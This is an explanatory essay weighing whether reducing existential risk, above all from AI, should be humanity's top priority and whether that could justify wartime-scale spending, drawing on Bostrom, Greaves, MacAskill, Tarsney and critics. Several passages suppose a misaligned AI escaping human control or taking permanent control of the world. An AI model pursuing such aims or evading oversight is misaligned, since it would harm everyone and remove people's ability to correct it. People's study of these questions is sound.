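# Existential risk reduction as humanity's top priority, and the comparison with a wartime economy

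## Existential risk and what it means to call something the top priority

An existential risk is a threat that could kill everyone or permanently prevent humanity from achieving most of what it otherwise might. Examples include large asteroids and newer threats such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some philosophers, economists and AI researchers believe that reducing existential risk, above all the risk from AI, should be humanity's top priority, and some of them call for devoting resources to it on the scale of a war.

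"Existential" risks include more than extinction, and "top priority" can mean at least three things, which require very different amounts of money and labour.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Later authors usually start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). A risk is existential if it could cause the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life", or if it could permanently destroy most of that life's "potential for desirable future development". Such an event is called an existential catastrophe, and "risk" refers either to the chance that it happens or to a hazard that could cause it.

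Bostrom's definition includes the word "premature" because humanity will end eventually whatever we do. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) points out that the heat death of the universe will end it, and that this would not be a catastrophe in any sense relevant to a decision. The definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" instead of *Homo sapiens* because humans might evolve into, or build, successors with everything that makes human lives matter, in which case the disappearance of the species need not be a loss. The word "potential" extends the definition to outcomes that people survive. Humanity might stagnate forever at a low level of technology, reach a very high level but waste nearly all of the value it could have created, or start well and ruin its prospects later. The word "desirable" makes the definition partly a value judgement, as Bostrom admits,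 so two people could agree on every fact about an outcome and still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe.

For extinction, the standard example is an asteroid ten kilometres across, like the one that struck 66 million years ago. Another impact of that size could plausibly kill everyone, though some scholars expect that a few populations would survive, according to the review by ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*. For an existential catastrophe without extinction, Greaves gives the case of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world, so that most future people live very badly. The influenza of 1918 was a global catastrophe from which humanity recovered. It killed between 1% and 5% of the people then alive, and yet, as Bostrom observes, it scarcely registers on a graph of world population over the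 century. (There is no agreed threshold for a "global catastrophe". ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions one definition that starts at 10 million deaths, which the 1918 influenza passes, and another that starts at 10% of the population, which it does not.)

The world regime differs from the influenza in being permanent, but permanence is hard to observe. Someone living just after such a takeover could not know whether the regime would last ten years or ten million. This is one reason Greaves leans towards defining existential catastrophe by the loss of value one should expect at the time, regardless of what happens later.

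AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment, which means making these systems pursue the intended aims. Researchers count AI among the existential risks because people might lose control of a system that plans better than they do and whose aims do not fully match theirs. Such a system could cause extinction through indifference to human survival, although ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that many research leaders think this highly unlikely.

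### Expected value and marginal value

Arguments for putting existential risk first nearly always rely on expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a health ministry has $10 million to spend. Insecticide-treated bednets against malaria save a life for about $4,000, according to a figure from the charity evaluator GiveWell cited in *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), so the money would save about 2,500 lives. Suppose also (these numbers are invented) that spending the $10 million on pandemic preparedness has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing an outbreak that would kill 20 million people. Its expected value is 20 million divided by 1,000, or 20,000 lives, which is eight times that of bednets even though there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that the money prevents nothing.

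Now the ministry finds another $10 million. The most useful laboratories and stockpiles are already funded, so spending this money on more of them would reduce the risk by only a further 1 in 10,000, saving 2,000 expected lives. Spending it on bednets would still save 2,500, on Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that the benefits of bednets grow in proportion to spending, so the second $10 million should go to bednets.

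Marginal value is the good that the next unit of money or effort would do, given what people already spend. It can fall below that of the alternative even while the average value stays much higher. In the example, $20 million of preparedness would save an average of 11,000 lives in expectation per $10 million, more than four times the figure for bednets, but the second $10 million would do more good if spent on bednets.

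Much of the literature on existential risk relies on longtermism, which Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe roughly as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Greaves and MacAskill defend a strong form, on which effects on the far future (say, more than 100 years from now) matter most in the most important decisions people face today. The decisions they have in mind are how a society or an individual should spend money when any cause is open to them, and which career to choose. Longtermism and the priority of existential risk are separate views. A longtermist might think there are better ways to help the far future than reducing existential risk, and someone with no interest in the far future might still care a lot about a hazard that could kill everyone now alive.

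### Three meanings of "top priority"

A person who calls existential risk reduction the top priority could be claiming any of the following:

- (a) Absolute priority: no other aim counts until humanity has met this one.
- (b) Priority at the margin: the next unit of money or effort does the most good here.
- (c) The largest share: this aim should take more of society's total resources than any other.

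Absolute priority would bind humanity as a whole in every decision, and hardly anyone defends it. Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offers it as "a rule of thumb" and says outright that there are other moral ends, so it isn't a defence of absolute priority, though it can look like one. He also points out that nobody can bring the risk to zero, since a physical catastrophe that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago might already be on its way. If every other aim had to wait until humanity was completely safe, we would therefore never pursue any of them.

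Bostrom claims that reducing existential risk should be "a dominant consideration" for anyone who acts out of impersonal concern for humankind, because the future could hold an enormous number of lives. His practical worry is that unrestricted altruism is scarce and that people fritter it away on feel-good projects. This is advice about how to use limited goodwill well, and it is closer to priority at the margin than to a plan for the whole economy.

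Priority at the margin matters to people deciding where the next unit of resources should go. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) lists these people as philanthropists with no constraints on the causes they support, talented individuals choosing careers, and some policymakers. They have an economic reason to expect good opportunities. Safety from existential catastrophe is what Bostrom calls a global public good, because nobody can exclude anyone else from it, and even a very large country that paid for it would capture only a small part of the benefit. Markets and states tend to supply too little of such goods, which leaves cheap improvements for anyone willing to fund them.

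A single donor can more or less ignore diminishing returns. If the world spends $1 billion a year on a problem, a gift of $1 million raises the total by a tenth of one per cent, so the next dollar does about as much good after the gift as it would have before. But the claim about the largest share concerns whole percentage points of national output, which only governments can redirect. At that scale, whether the claim holds depends almost entirely on how fast the returns fall.

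### How the margin and the share come apart

Greaves and Tarsney consider a simplified case in which the world spends 0.001% of its output, about $1 billion a year, on reducing existential risk. They assume that one more dollar spent this way does ten times as much good as one more dollar for a person living on $500 a year. They also assume logarithmic returns, meaning that every doubling of spending produces the same improvement. The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to total spending, so at ten times the spending, it does a tenth as much good.

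With those numbers priority at the margin clearly holds. The best total, though, turns out to be small, and the arithmetic takes two steps:

1. Raise spending tenfold, to $10 billion a year, and an extra dollar on existential risk does no more good than an extra dollar for the very poor at their present income.
2. In the best allocation, everyone shares the remaining income equally, at about $12,500 a head. An extra dollar does only a twenty-fifth as much for a person on $12,500 as for a person on $500. Spending on existential risk can therefore grow by another factor of 25 before the two uses of money draw level.

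Multiplying 25 by ten puts the optimum at roughly $250 billion a year, or slightly under 0.25% of world output. That would be an enormous increase for the field, but it would leave more than 99.7% of the world's income for everything else. Existential risk reduction is the top priority at the margin when spending begins to rise toward this level, but at no point should it receive the largest share of resources.

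The result depends heavily on how much more good the next dollar does when spent on existential risk than when given to the very poor. If it does 10,000 times as much good, instead of ten times, the same model puts optimal spending at about 71% of world output, which leaves roughly $3,570 per person per year to live on. Greaves and Tarsney have the impression that some longtermists put the ratio at ten or less and others at 10,000 or more. They think the whole range can reasonably be defended, because estimates of how many future people a catastrophe would prevent from existing differ by tens of orders of magnitude. They also call the case for the model's logarithmic rule far from conclusive, and use it only for lack of a better one. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed the rule for the growth of scientific knowledge, and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for extending it to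 problems of unknown difficulty.

Even if the next dollar does the most good when spent on reducing existential risk, whether most dollars should go there depends on how large that advantage is today and how quickly it shrinks as spending rises. The usual argument for longtermism includes an estimate of the present advantage but not of how quickly it shrinks. Greaves and Tarsney conclude that the argument supports only a "minimal" version of longtermism, on which key decision-makers should direct significantly more resources to the risks from technology. That might mean less than 2% of world output. On an "expansive" version, they should keep spending on the far future even after more than half of world output has gone there. Greaves and Tarsney consider the arguments for this version much more speculative, but leave open that it may be true.

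### The 2023 statement on extinction

The best-known public appeal on the subject is more modest than any of the three claims. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), a single sentence, says that the world should treat lowering the chance of human extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

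"A global priority" means one priority among several, and "alongside" puts AI level with two other dangers, not above them. A signatory need not think that the next dollar does most good in AI safety, let alone that AI safety should get the largest share of any resource. The statement also covers only extinction, so it leaves out, for instance, a permanent world dictatorship. The vagueness was at least partly deliberate. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reports that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, told the New York Times he kept the statement short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics. The long list of signatories is therefore good evidence that many experts take the danger seriously, but very weak evidence about how much they would spend on it.

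The audience is broader too. In the press release, Hendrycks spoke to the AI industry and to governments around the world. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* reports that Hendrycks also told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". He did compare the effort needed with the world's cooperation to reduce the risks of nuclear war, saying that the dangers from future AI called for "the same level of effort". That is a bigger request than the statement itself, but a comparison with international cooperation does not give a share of economic output.

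### What the wartime comparison requires

In a wartime economy, the state uses finance and command to redirect a large share of output, labour and materials to one purpose. Making existential risk reduction the top priority at the margin gives no reason to do that. A donor who accepts this priority can give money, a graduate can change career plans, and a ministry can add a budget line, while nearly everyone else carries on as before. Even the 250-fold increase in the first version of Greaves and Tarsney's example would come to 0.25 per cent of income, which governments could raise through ordinary taxes.

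The comparison therefore needs the claim about the largest share, or something near it. Existential risk reduction would have to be worth a large part of what a society produces, even if that took people and materials away from hospitals, schools, housing and other uses, though it would not have to outrank every other item of spending. Greaves and Tarsney sketch an extreme case in which most workers detect asteroids, do mathematics for AI safety or hunt bioterrorists, a few grow rice and beans to keep the others alive, and healthcare gets little money because letting nature take its course is cheaper. They doubt that such a society could be stable, given how people react to such demands. A real mobilisation could stop well short of this, but its advocates would still have to show that the last hundred billion dollars and the last hundred thousand workers moved into existential risk reduction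 would do more good there than in their previous uses.

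## The argument from the size of the future

Most of the case for putting existential risk first comes from the number of people who might live in the future. The argument has five premises:

1. The future could contain vastly more people than are alive today.
2. Their lives count as much as ours, and the value of separate lives adds up.
3. An existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all of that value.
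4. People today can lower the probability of such a catastrophe.
5. We should do whatever has the highest expected value.

Anyone who accepts all five premises should conclude that even a very small cut in existential risk does more good than almost anything else the same money could buy. In *The moral case for long-term thinking* (2021), MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley start from the first two, that an astronomical number of people could exist and that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. According to *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), all the recent defences of longtermism appeal to this astronomical scale in some way.

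### What a tiny cut in the risk is worth

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom begins with Earth alone. He supposes that the planet will stay habitable for another billion years and that at least a billion people could live on it sustainably. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of about a hundred years each. Now take a project that lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 1 in 100 million, or 10^-8. Its expected value is

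10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives.

The project is worth as much as a guarantee of saving 100 million people, although it almost certainly won't make a difference. Whether anyone should act on chances that small is a separate dispute. Bostrom calls this Earth-only estimate his most conservative. If humans settled other star systems, he thinks there could be at least 10^34 years of biological human life, and if most future minds ran on computers, at least 10^54. The argument doesn't need these larger figures, and it is less speculative without them. But even the Earth-only estimate depends on humanity surviving for the full billion years after escaping this danger. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that the true value is far lower.

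To show how much would be lost in extinction, Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second would end a human history that might otherwise continue for another billion years.

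This holds only if the survivors recover. If the population stayed at 1% of its old size permanently, the smaller war would prevent 99% of future lives, and the difference Parfit cared about would shrink to the remaining 1%. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden formalize this point in a chapter that Alexandrie outlines in Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025). They divide the percentage of future lives a disaster would prevent by the percentage of current people it would kill. Extinction scores 100/100, or 1. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would also score 1 if the population never recovered, and preventing it would then be no less cost-effective than preventing extinction. Of the three population models they examine, only the Malthusian one clearly predicts a recovery after a pandemic that kills people but leaves buildings and machines standing. None predicts a recovery after a disaster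 that destroys people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion.

This weakens the case for ranking extinction above other large disasters, though it doesn't make extinction any less bad. It does less to weaken the case for prioritizing existential risk as a whole, because a deep enough collapse with no recovery is also an existential catastrophe.

### Why safety matters more than speed

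To someone who wants as many good lives as possible, the same numbers may at first seem to support a different priority, which is to develop technology as fast as humanity can. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, has about 10^13 stars with room for 10^10 people around each. On these assumptions, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second that settling it is delayed.

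Bostrom concludes instead that reducing existential risk matters more than settling space sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, while our actions are unlikely to change the date of settlement by more than years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. He says that for standard utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", a much stronger claim than his 2013 rule of thumb.

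In the same thread, Toby Ord summarises his more general model, which gives a similar result. If humanity reached every milestone a year earlier, the gain would not grow with the length of its future, whereas the gain from avoiding extinction would. If this faster progress also brought humanity's end forward by a year, its value would be negative. Ord allows an exception if value keeps growing exponentially until the end, but he doubts that it will over the very long run.

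### The case for strong longtermism

Bostrom calculates the value of a reduction in risk but not its cost. Greaves and MacAskill include the cost. They use bednets, which save 0.025 lives per $100, as a rough ceiling on how much good money can do in the near future, and then estimate how much good $100 does for the far future under three assumptions about the expected number of future people. The lowest, 10^14, corresponds to ten billion lives per century on Earth for a million years, with no chance of space settlement or conscious machines. They think any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24.

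| Use of $100 | 10^14 future people | 10^18 | 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 lives | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Health systems that can stop pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety research and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Bednets (near-future lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the lowest population estimate, neither asteroid detection nor pandemic preparedness beats bednets, so the argument relies entirely on AI. The AI figure also has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, which they consider highly conservative, and suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would remove 1% of that risk. They acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports such estimates. But their estimate could be much too high without changing the result. Even with 10^14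 future people, the $1 billion would beat bednets if it lowered the risk by more than 1 in 400 million. A sceptic about the AI figure therefore has to believe that the money would do almost nothing or might well do harm.

Greaves and MacAskill respond to the worry that the effects of anything we do now will fade with time. They argue that some conditions persist once the world enters them, so our actions could have lasting effects if they change which of these conditions the world ends up in. Extinction is one such condition. Another would be permanent control of the world by a superintelligent AI system (one far better than people at nearly every intellectual task), or by a dictator who used such a system to make his ideology permanent.

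So far they have assumed total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their total well-being. They then drop parts of it. They think an aversion to risk makes the case stronger, because the spending reduces the chance of disaster, and that giving extra weight to the worst off has much the same effect. They can't drop the assumption that later lives count as much as earlier ones, because even a modest yearly discount on future well-being would defeat the argument. They also don't claim that the argument works for every view of population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with the value of creating people.

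### People who would never exist

Most people think a couple who decide not to have a child wrong nobody, because the child never exists. On person-affecting views, the same reasoning applies to whole populations, because an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Extinction would then be terrible for the people it killed, but the absence of 10^16 later people would be no loss. Someone with this view can agree that future people will matter fully if they exist, but would reject premise 3, that an existential catastrophe destroys nearly all the value at stake.

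Bostrom estimated in 2003 that sudden extinction would cut about 40 years from the life of each of the roughly six billion people then alive. He thought this loss would be in the same "big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease if none of those people would otherwise have lived to enjoy the settlement of space.

Greaves and MacAskill reply with a different example. If a dictator uses AI to take permanent control of the world, the future population will be large whether or not anyone stops him, but stopping him would affect how well those people live. On nearly every view of population ethics, we have a reason to improve the lives of people who will exist anyway. This reply works well for the dictator case, but it does not support the case for asteroid defence, and it covers only some AI catastrophes. In a takeover that killed all humans, it would work only if the AI systems that replaced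 us could live well or badly. If they had no experiences, the takeover would amount to extinction, and the person-affecting objection would apply in full.

A stricter, "narrow" version of the view holds that we cannot compare two futures that contain different people. Almost any large policy affects which couples meet and when they conceive, so different people would live under the dictator than without him, and no individual ends up better off because we stopped him. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Greaves and MacAskill point out that the same reasoning would remove most of the case for fighting climate change, since most of the expected damage will fall on people whose existence depends on climate policy. They think this result is clearly wrong, and it is hard to disagree. But the climate example does not answer the original objection, because extinction determines whether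 anyone will live at all, and a person can care about the quality of future lives without thinking that there must be any.

Mogensen (2019, *Staking our future*) uses the non-identity problem against premise 5 instead. It might be better if a woman waited a few years and had a different, happier child, but he argues that she need not have a duty to wait. If so, a happier future population could be better without anyone being obliged to bring it about.

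### Futures that contain suffering

Many people think that we should not conceive a child who would live in agony, but that we have no matching reason to conceive one who would be happy. If this asymmetry is right, the size of the future counts against survival. Suppose one in a thousand of Bostrom's 10^16 lives would be worse than never existing. That makes 10^13 terrible lives, which the happy lives would not offset. Extinction would then prevent more harm than it caused, so premise 3 would have the wrong sign. Someone who counts happiness but gives suffering much more weight might reach the same conclusion.

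This is harder to dismiss when animals are counted. In another chapter outlined in the thread, Heather Browning and Walter Veit argue that animals already outnumber humans by orders of magnitude, that many of them suffer significantly, and that their interests probably dominate the total unless we give animal welfare an implausibly low weight. If humanity lasts another billion years, animal farming might also continue for that long.

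Greaves and MacAskill again turn to the AI scenarios. If a long-lasting civilisation will exist in any case, it is worth making it better, even if it would have been better for it not to exist. This argument defends work to improve the future, but not work to ensure that such a civilisation exists.

A more direct reply is that the strict asymmetry makes a planet with billions of flourishing people and one miserable person worse than a lifeless planet, which few people can accept. Weaker forms avoid this, but they make the case for protecting the future depend on what that future will be like. Bostrom expects that any civilisation capable of settling space would probably also be able to give its members lives worth living. He is probably right, but it is much less clear that such a civilisation would use that ability for everyone who can suffer, given how rich countries treat farm animals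 now.

### Adding up small claims

Some philosophers grant that saving the far future would be best and still deny that we ought to do it. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) illustrates their position with a driverless train heading for an unconscious man. A bystander can stop the train, but stopping it will make every passenger slightly late. It seems she must stop it however many passengers there are, even though for some enormous number the delays would add up to more harm than one death. One explanation is that nobody suffers the combined delay. Each passenger can complain only about being slightly late, and none of these complaints is nearly as strong as the man's.

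Curran then imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, with two options:

- pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients who would otherwise die
- fund AI security research in a country of 100 million people, who face a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all, and so halve the risk

The research saves 50 lives in expectation (100 million people × a 1 in 2 million chance each), five times as many as the treatment. But each patient gains nearly a whole life from Arthur's help, while each citizen gains only a 1 in 2 million chance of one. If Arthur has to justify his choice to each person separately, each patient's claim is far stronger than any citizen's.

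Asking about whoever would die, instead of about each named citizen, doesn't help much. With many small independent risks, such as car accidents, we can be almost sure that somebody will die unless we act, and that person's claim is strong. A single catastrophe kills everyone or no one, so the chance that the research saves anybody is still only 1 in 2 million.

Curran's argument does not depend on rejecting all adding up of people's claims. On the more moderate views she describes, claims can be combined if each is serious enough compared with the one on the other side, so saving ten people from quadriplegia might outweigh saving one from death. On these views, a claim to a 1 in 2 million chance of survival is too weak to be combined. She argues that longtermism conflicts with both these moderate views and those that reject all adding up. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*,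 she makes a related argument that longtermism is largely incompatible with contractualism, a theory that requires us to be able to justify our acts to each person they affect.

All this leaves the value premises alone. The premise it rejects is the last one, that we should do whatever has the highest expected value. (A few philosophers go further and deny that small harms ever add up to something worse than a death. They reject the second half of premise 2, but Curran finds their position less plausible and sets it aside.)

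Greaves and MacAskill think the objection would also rule out obligations that people do have. By fighting in the Second World War, a British man would have made almost no difference to any particular person's prospects, and the same is true of someone who votes. Yet such people are sometimes obliged to act, and the most natural explanation is that so much is at stake in total. But Greaves and MacAskill concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves leaving identified people to die, as Arthur would.

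The size of the risk may matter more here than the theory. If a government programme could cut everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, each citizen would have a claim to a 1 in 100 chance of being saved. That claim would be 20,000 times stronger than those in Arthur's case, and a moderate view might well allow such claims to combine. The objection is strongest where the argument relies on huge numbers of people to make up for tiny probabilities.

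### Special duties to the living

Parents care more about their own children than about strangers, and few people think this is wrong. In *Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel (2022) applies the same idea to future generations. He draws on Confucian ethics, in which concern is strongest for close family and weakens through more distant relatives, neighbours and compatriots. He cares intensely about his children, somewhat about the grandchildren they might have, and only a little about descendants sixty generations from now. He cares about as little for descendants a thousand generations away, so he is not discounting lives simply for being later. Schwitzgebel rejects the first half of premise 2, that future lives count as much as ours.

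If partiality only means giving distant lives a lower weight, a large enough future can still outweigh the present. Counting each future life at a thousandth of a present one reduces Bostrom's 100 million lives to the equivalent of 100,000. Greaves and MacAskill likewise doubt that plausible forms of partiality would discount the future steeply enough to defeat longtermism. But loyalty may not work by giving lives relative weights. A father who saves his daughter instead of two strangers has not calculated that her life is worth more than theirs, and he need not say how many strangers would change his mind. If so, no number of future people would automatically outweigh what we owe to those around us.

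The practical disagreement is smaller than it looks. Schwitzgebel agrees that people take existential risks too lightly, and he thinks a 1 in 100 chance of extinction should be a major focus of global attention. He objects to justifying this by what might happen a million years from now, partly because he worries that such thoughts are intoxicating and could distract us from people in need today.

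### How much the present generation would owe

The five premises set no limit on sacrifice. By Bostrom's figures, cutting existential risk by 10^-8 is worth as much as saving 100 million lives. Saving that many people with bednets, at $4,000 a life, would cost $400 billion if the price stayed the same at that scale, so the cut is worth $400 billion. A cut of a full percentage point is worth a million times more, or about 4,000 years of the world's current output. The premises would therefore commit us to giving up half of everything the world produces this year in exchange for that percentage point. The only limits would be practical, since extra spending eventually buys little more safety and people who go hungry do worse research.

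Mogensen argues in *Moral demands and the far future* that philosophers who have long complained that utilitarianism is too demanding misunderstood the problem. They usually had in mind what the rich should give to the poor, but utilitarianism seems to imply that duties to improve the long-term future override any duty to help people who are badly off now. The burden would therefore fall on the world's poorest as well as on donors, because the poorest would lose the aid that went to the future instead.

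How much we would have to give up to help someone is no evidence about how much their life matters. So it seems a mistake to conclude, as *Care and demandingness* says people sometimes do, that future generations must matter less because otherwise we would have to sacrifice so much for them. It makes more sense to keep the value premises and reject premise 5. Perhaps morality doesn't require us to do the most good when that means giving up most of what we have.

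Greaves and MacAskill accept that there may be such a limit, and they offer an argument that does not assume utilitarianism. They argue that people ought to choose one of the best options when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small and no serious moral prohibition would be violated. They suggest that in wartime, for example, people plausibly no longer have their ordinary freedoms to buy luxuries, live with their families and even avoid serious danger. They do not think that high stakes would justify atrocities, because the prohibitions on atrocities are close to absolute and there is almost always another way to do a similar amount of good.

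The argument is most convincing for a donor choosing between charities, who gives up nothing extra by choosing a different one. Greaves and MacAskill admit that it is less clear when applied to how much a whole society should spend. They answer that even if there is a cap on what morality can require, society is nowhere near it. That is very plausible at present levels of spending, but it leaves open where the cap is. In a footnote, they say they aren't sure that strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its output on the best ways of helping the far future. They argue for spending a lot more than we do now, but they don't claim that their argument would support spending a wartime share of the economy.

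### Reasons to survive that do not depend on numbers

A person could reject several of the premises and still want humanity to survive. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases this area of ethics on a commitment to the future of humanity as a vast shared project. The project includes the search for knowledge, the arts, the hope for a more just society and people's interest in their grandchildren's lives. Adams thinks we owe it some loyalty, and extinction would end it. Bostrom adds that we may have duties as custodians of what our ancestors left us, and that extinction would frustrate many of the strongest preferences of people alive now. Religious believers may think it wrong to destroy God's creation. More unusually, *Eigenism* (2026) proposes that we should care about the future because it continues our own pattern, so harm to the future does not need a particular victim.

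These reasons are a good answer to the claim that only utilitarians should worry about extinction. They also avoid the problem of people who would never exist, since the loss is to a tradition or to people who have already lived or are living now. However, Bostrom cites the philosopher James Lenman, who argues that it largely does not matter when humanity ends, provided that it does not end too soon.

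These other arguments cannot replace the argument from numbers, though, because they do not get stronger as the number of possible future people rises. Our debt to our ancestors is no greater if 10^16 people might come after us than if a few billion might. Bostrom grants that the priority of reducing existential risk may vary a lot between moral theories. Someone who wants to hand on what earlier generations built has good reason to make large sacrifices if there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing it all, but very little reason to make them if they would reduce the risk by only 1 in 100 million.

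## Whether survival should crowd out every other aim

Even if the argument from the size of the future succeeds, and effects on the distant future matter more than anything else, it doesn't follow that all effort on the future's behalf should go to reducing existential risk, because a humanity that survives might do well or badly. Under Bostrom's maxipok rule, only the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe counts, so making a surviving civilisation better does not. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that even committed longtermists should reject the rule, since following it could lead them to miss better options and sometimes to do harm.

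### Surviving and surviving well

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord plots humanity's value at each moment as a curve, so the area under it is the value of the whole future. Preventing extinction stops the curve from ending early, while better institutions might raise it at every later date.

MacAskill and Assadi separate these two effects with some simple algebra. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, with a catastrophe counting as zero. If doing nothing useful gives P₀ and K₀, and an action gives P₁ and K₁, then the action adds

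(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

They call the first term the action's existential impact and the second its trajectory impact. Maxipok counts only the first.

Take an invented case in which the risk of catastrophe is 10% and a future without one is worth 100 units. A foundation can pay for one of two projects:

| Choice | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value if avoided | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
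| Neither project | 90% | 100 | 90 |
| Cut the risk by one percentage point | 91% | 100 | 91 |
| Make surviving futures 2% better | 90% | 102 | 91.8 |

Improving the surviving futures adds 1.8 units and cutting the risk adds only 1, but a foundation that followed maxipok would still cut the risk. The comparison depends on how dangerous the world is. At a 10% risk, a one-percentage-point cut is worth about as much as a 1.1% improvement in surviving futures. At a 90% risk, the same cut is worth as much as a 10% improvement, because an improvement only matters if humanity survives. People who think catastrophe is likely therefore have more reason to follow maxipok than people who think it unlikely.

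MacAskill and Assadi give an example in which following maxipok does harm. In it, small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone, and governments are deciding whether to form a strong world government. A world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also permanently increase authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable at every later time. The expected value of the future is 99 units without the world government and 95 with it.

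These examples show that maxipok can go wrong, but not that it often does. If nobody can change the value of surviving futures by even one or two per cent, the second term is always close to zero and the rule works well.

### Whether futures come in only two kinds

MacAskill and Assadi use the name Dichotomy for the assumption that would justify maxipok. Under this assumption, possible futures cluster into very good ones and ones with little or no value, with hardly any in between, and nothing we do can change this pattern. If Dichotomy is true, people can do a lot of good by making a very good future more likely, but very little by improving futures within a cluster. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is more useful the more sharply likely futures divide in this way.

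His reason was partly that many sufficiently good civilisations might drift towards the best track over time, much as a planet's gravity captures an object that comes close enough. Wealth could be one cause of this drift, because people soon run out of selfish things to buy, but there is always more good to do. Even someone with a weak wish to do good might eventually spend nearly everything on it.

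MacAskill and Assadi doubt this. Some selfish wishes have no natural limit, such as a collector's wish to own ever more of the universe. Rivals who each want to be the richest person alive could use up any amount of wealth. People who do spend on moral aims may have the wrong ones, such as filling the galaxy with temples to their god. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid arguments that could change his mind.

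Dichotomy might also be true because there is a limit to how good the future can be. If a hundred billion people were living happily and freely on a restored Earth, few of us would accept a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of something better. This suggests that such a world already has much of the value any future could have. If so, most civilisations that survive and behave decently may end up near the limit.

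The limit has to fall within a narrow range, though, low enough for most surviving civilisations to get near it but high enough that we are not near it already. A more serious problem is that suffering does not seem to have a similar limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems roughly ten times as bad. On this view, the worst possible future, in which someone filled about 10^22 reachable star systems with suffering, would be over 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. Even a tiny chance of it would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, and nobody who believed that would follow maxipok.

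The remaining argument is that the best use of resources, which MacAskill and Assadi call "valorium", may be thousands of times better than almost any other likely use. A civilisation that didn't produce valorium would then produce something almost worthless by comparison. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which is some evidence that value can vary this much. But most people would probably prefer ten years as good as their best moments to a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible, with ten neutral years otherwise. This suggests they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than anything they have known. However, human intuitions are poor evidence about minds very different from ours, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

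### Divided resources and divided opinions

Their own case against Dichotomy rests on two more general points. One is that groups with different values may divide the universe's resources between them. If valorium is a thousand times better than anything else, and the groups that want to produce it control 30% of the star systems, the future is worth about 30% of the best possible one. With a different share it could be worth 5% or 80%, and people alive at the time of the division might be able to change the shares a little.

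A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper posted on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can), thinks that division could support Dichotomy instead. With vast numbers of independent groups, the good and bad territories would average out, so nearly all surviving futures would be about equally valuable and the average would be hard to shift. It would then be best to make sure humanity survived until the division. This is a good reply if the groups are independent. But if they all inherit their values from a few governments or companies, they could all go wrong in the same way, and the average would depend heavily on what those few were like.

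The other general point is that someone who thinks Dichotomy is as likely as not still can't ignore the middle of the range. Suppose she is evenly split between a theory on which every surviving future is near the maximum of 100 and one on which surviving futures range evenly from 0 to 100. She should then think there is a 25% chance that a surviving future would be worth less than half the maximum.

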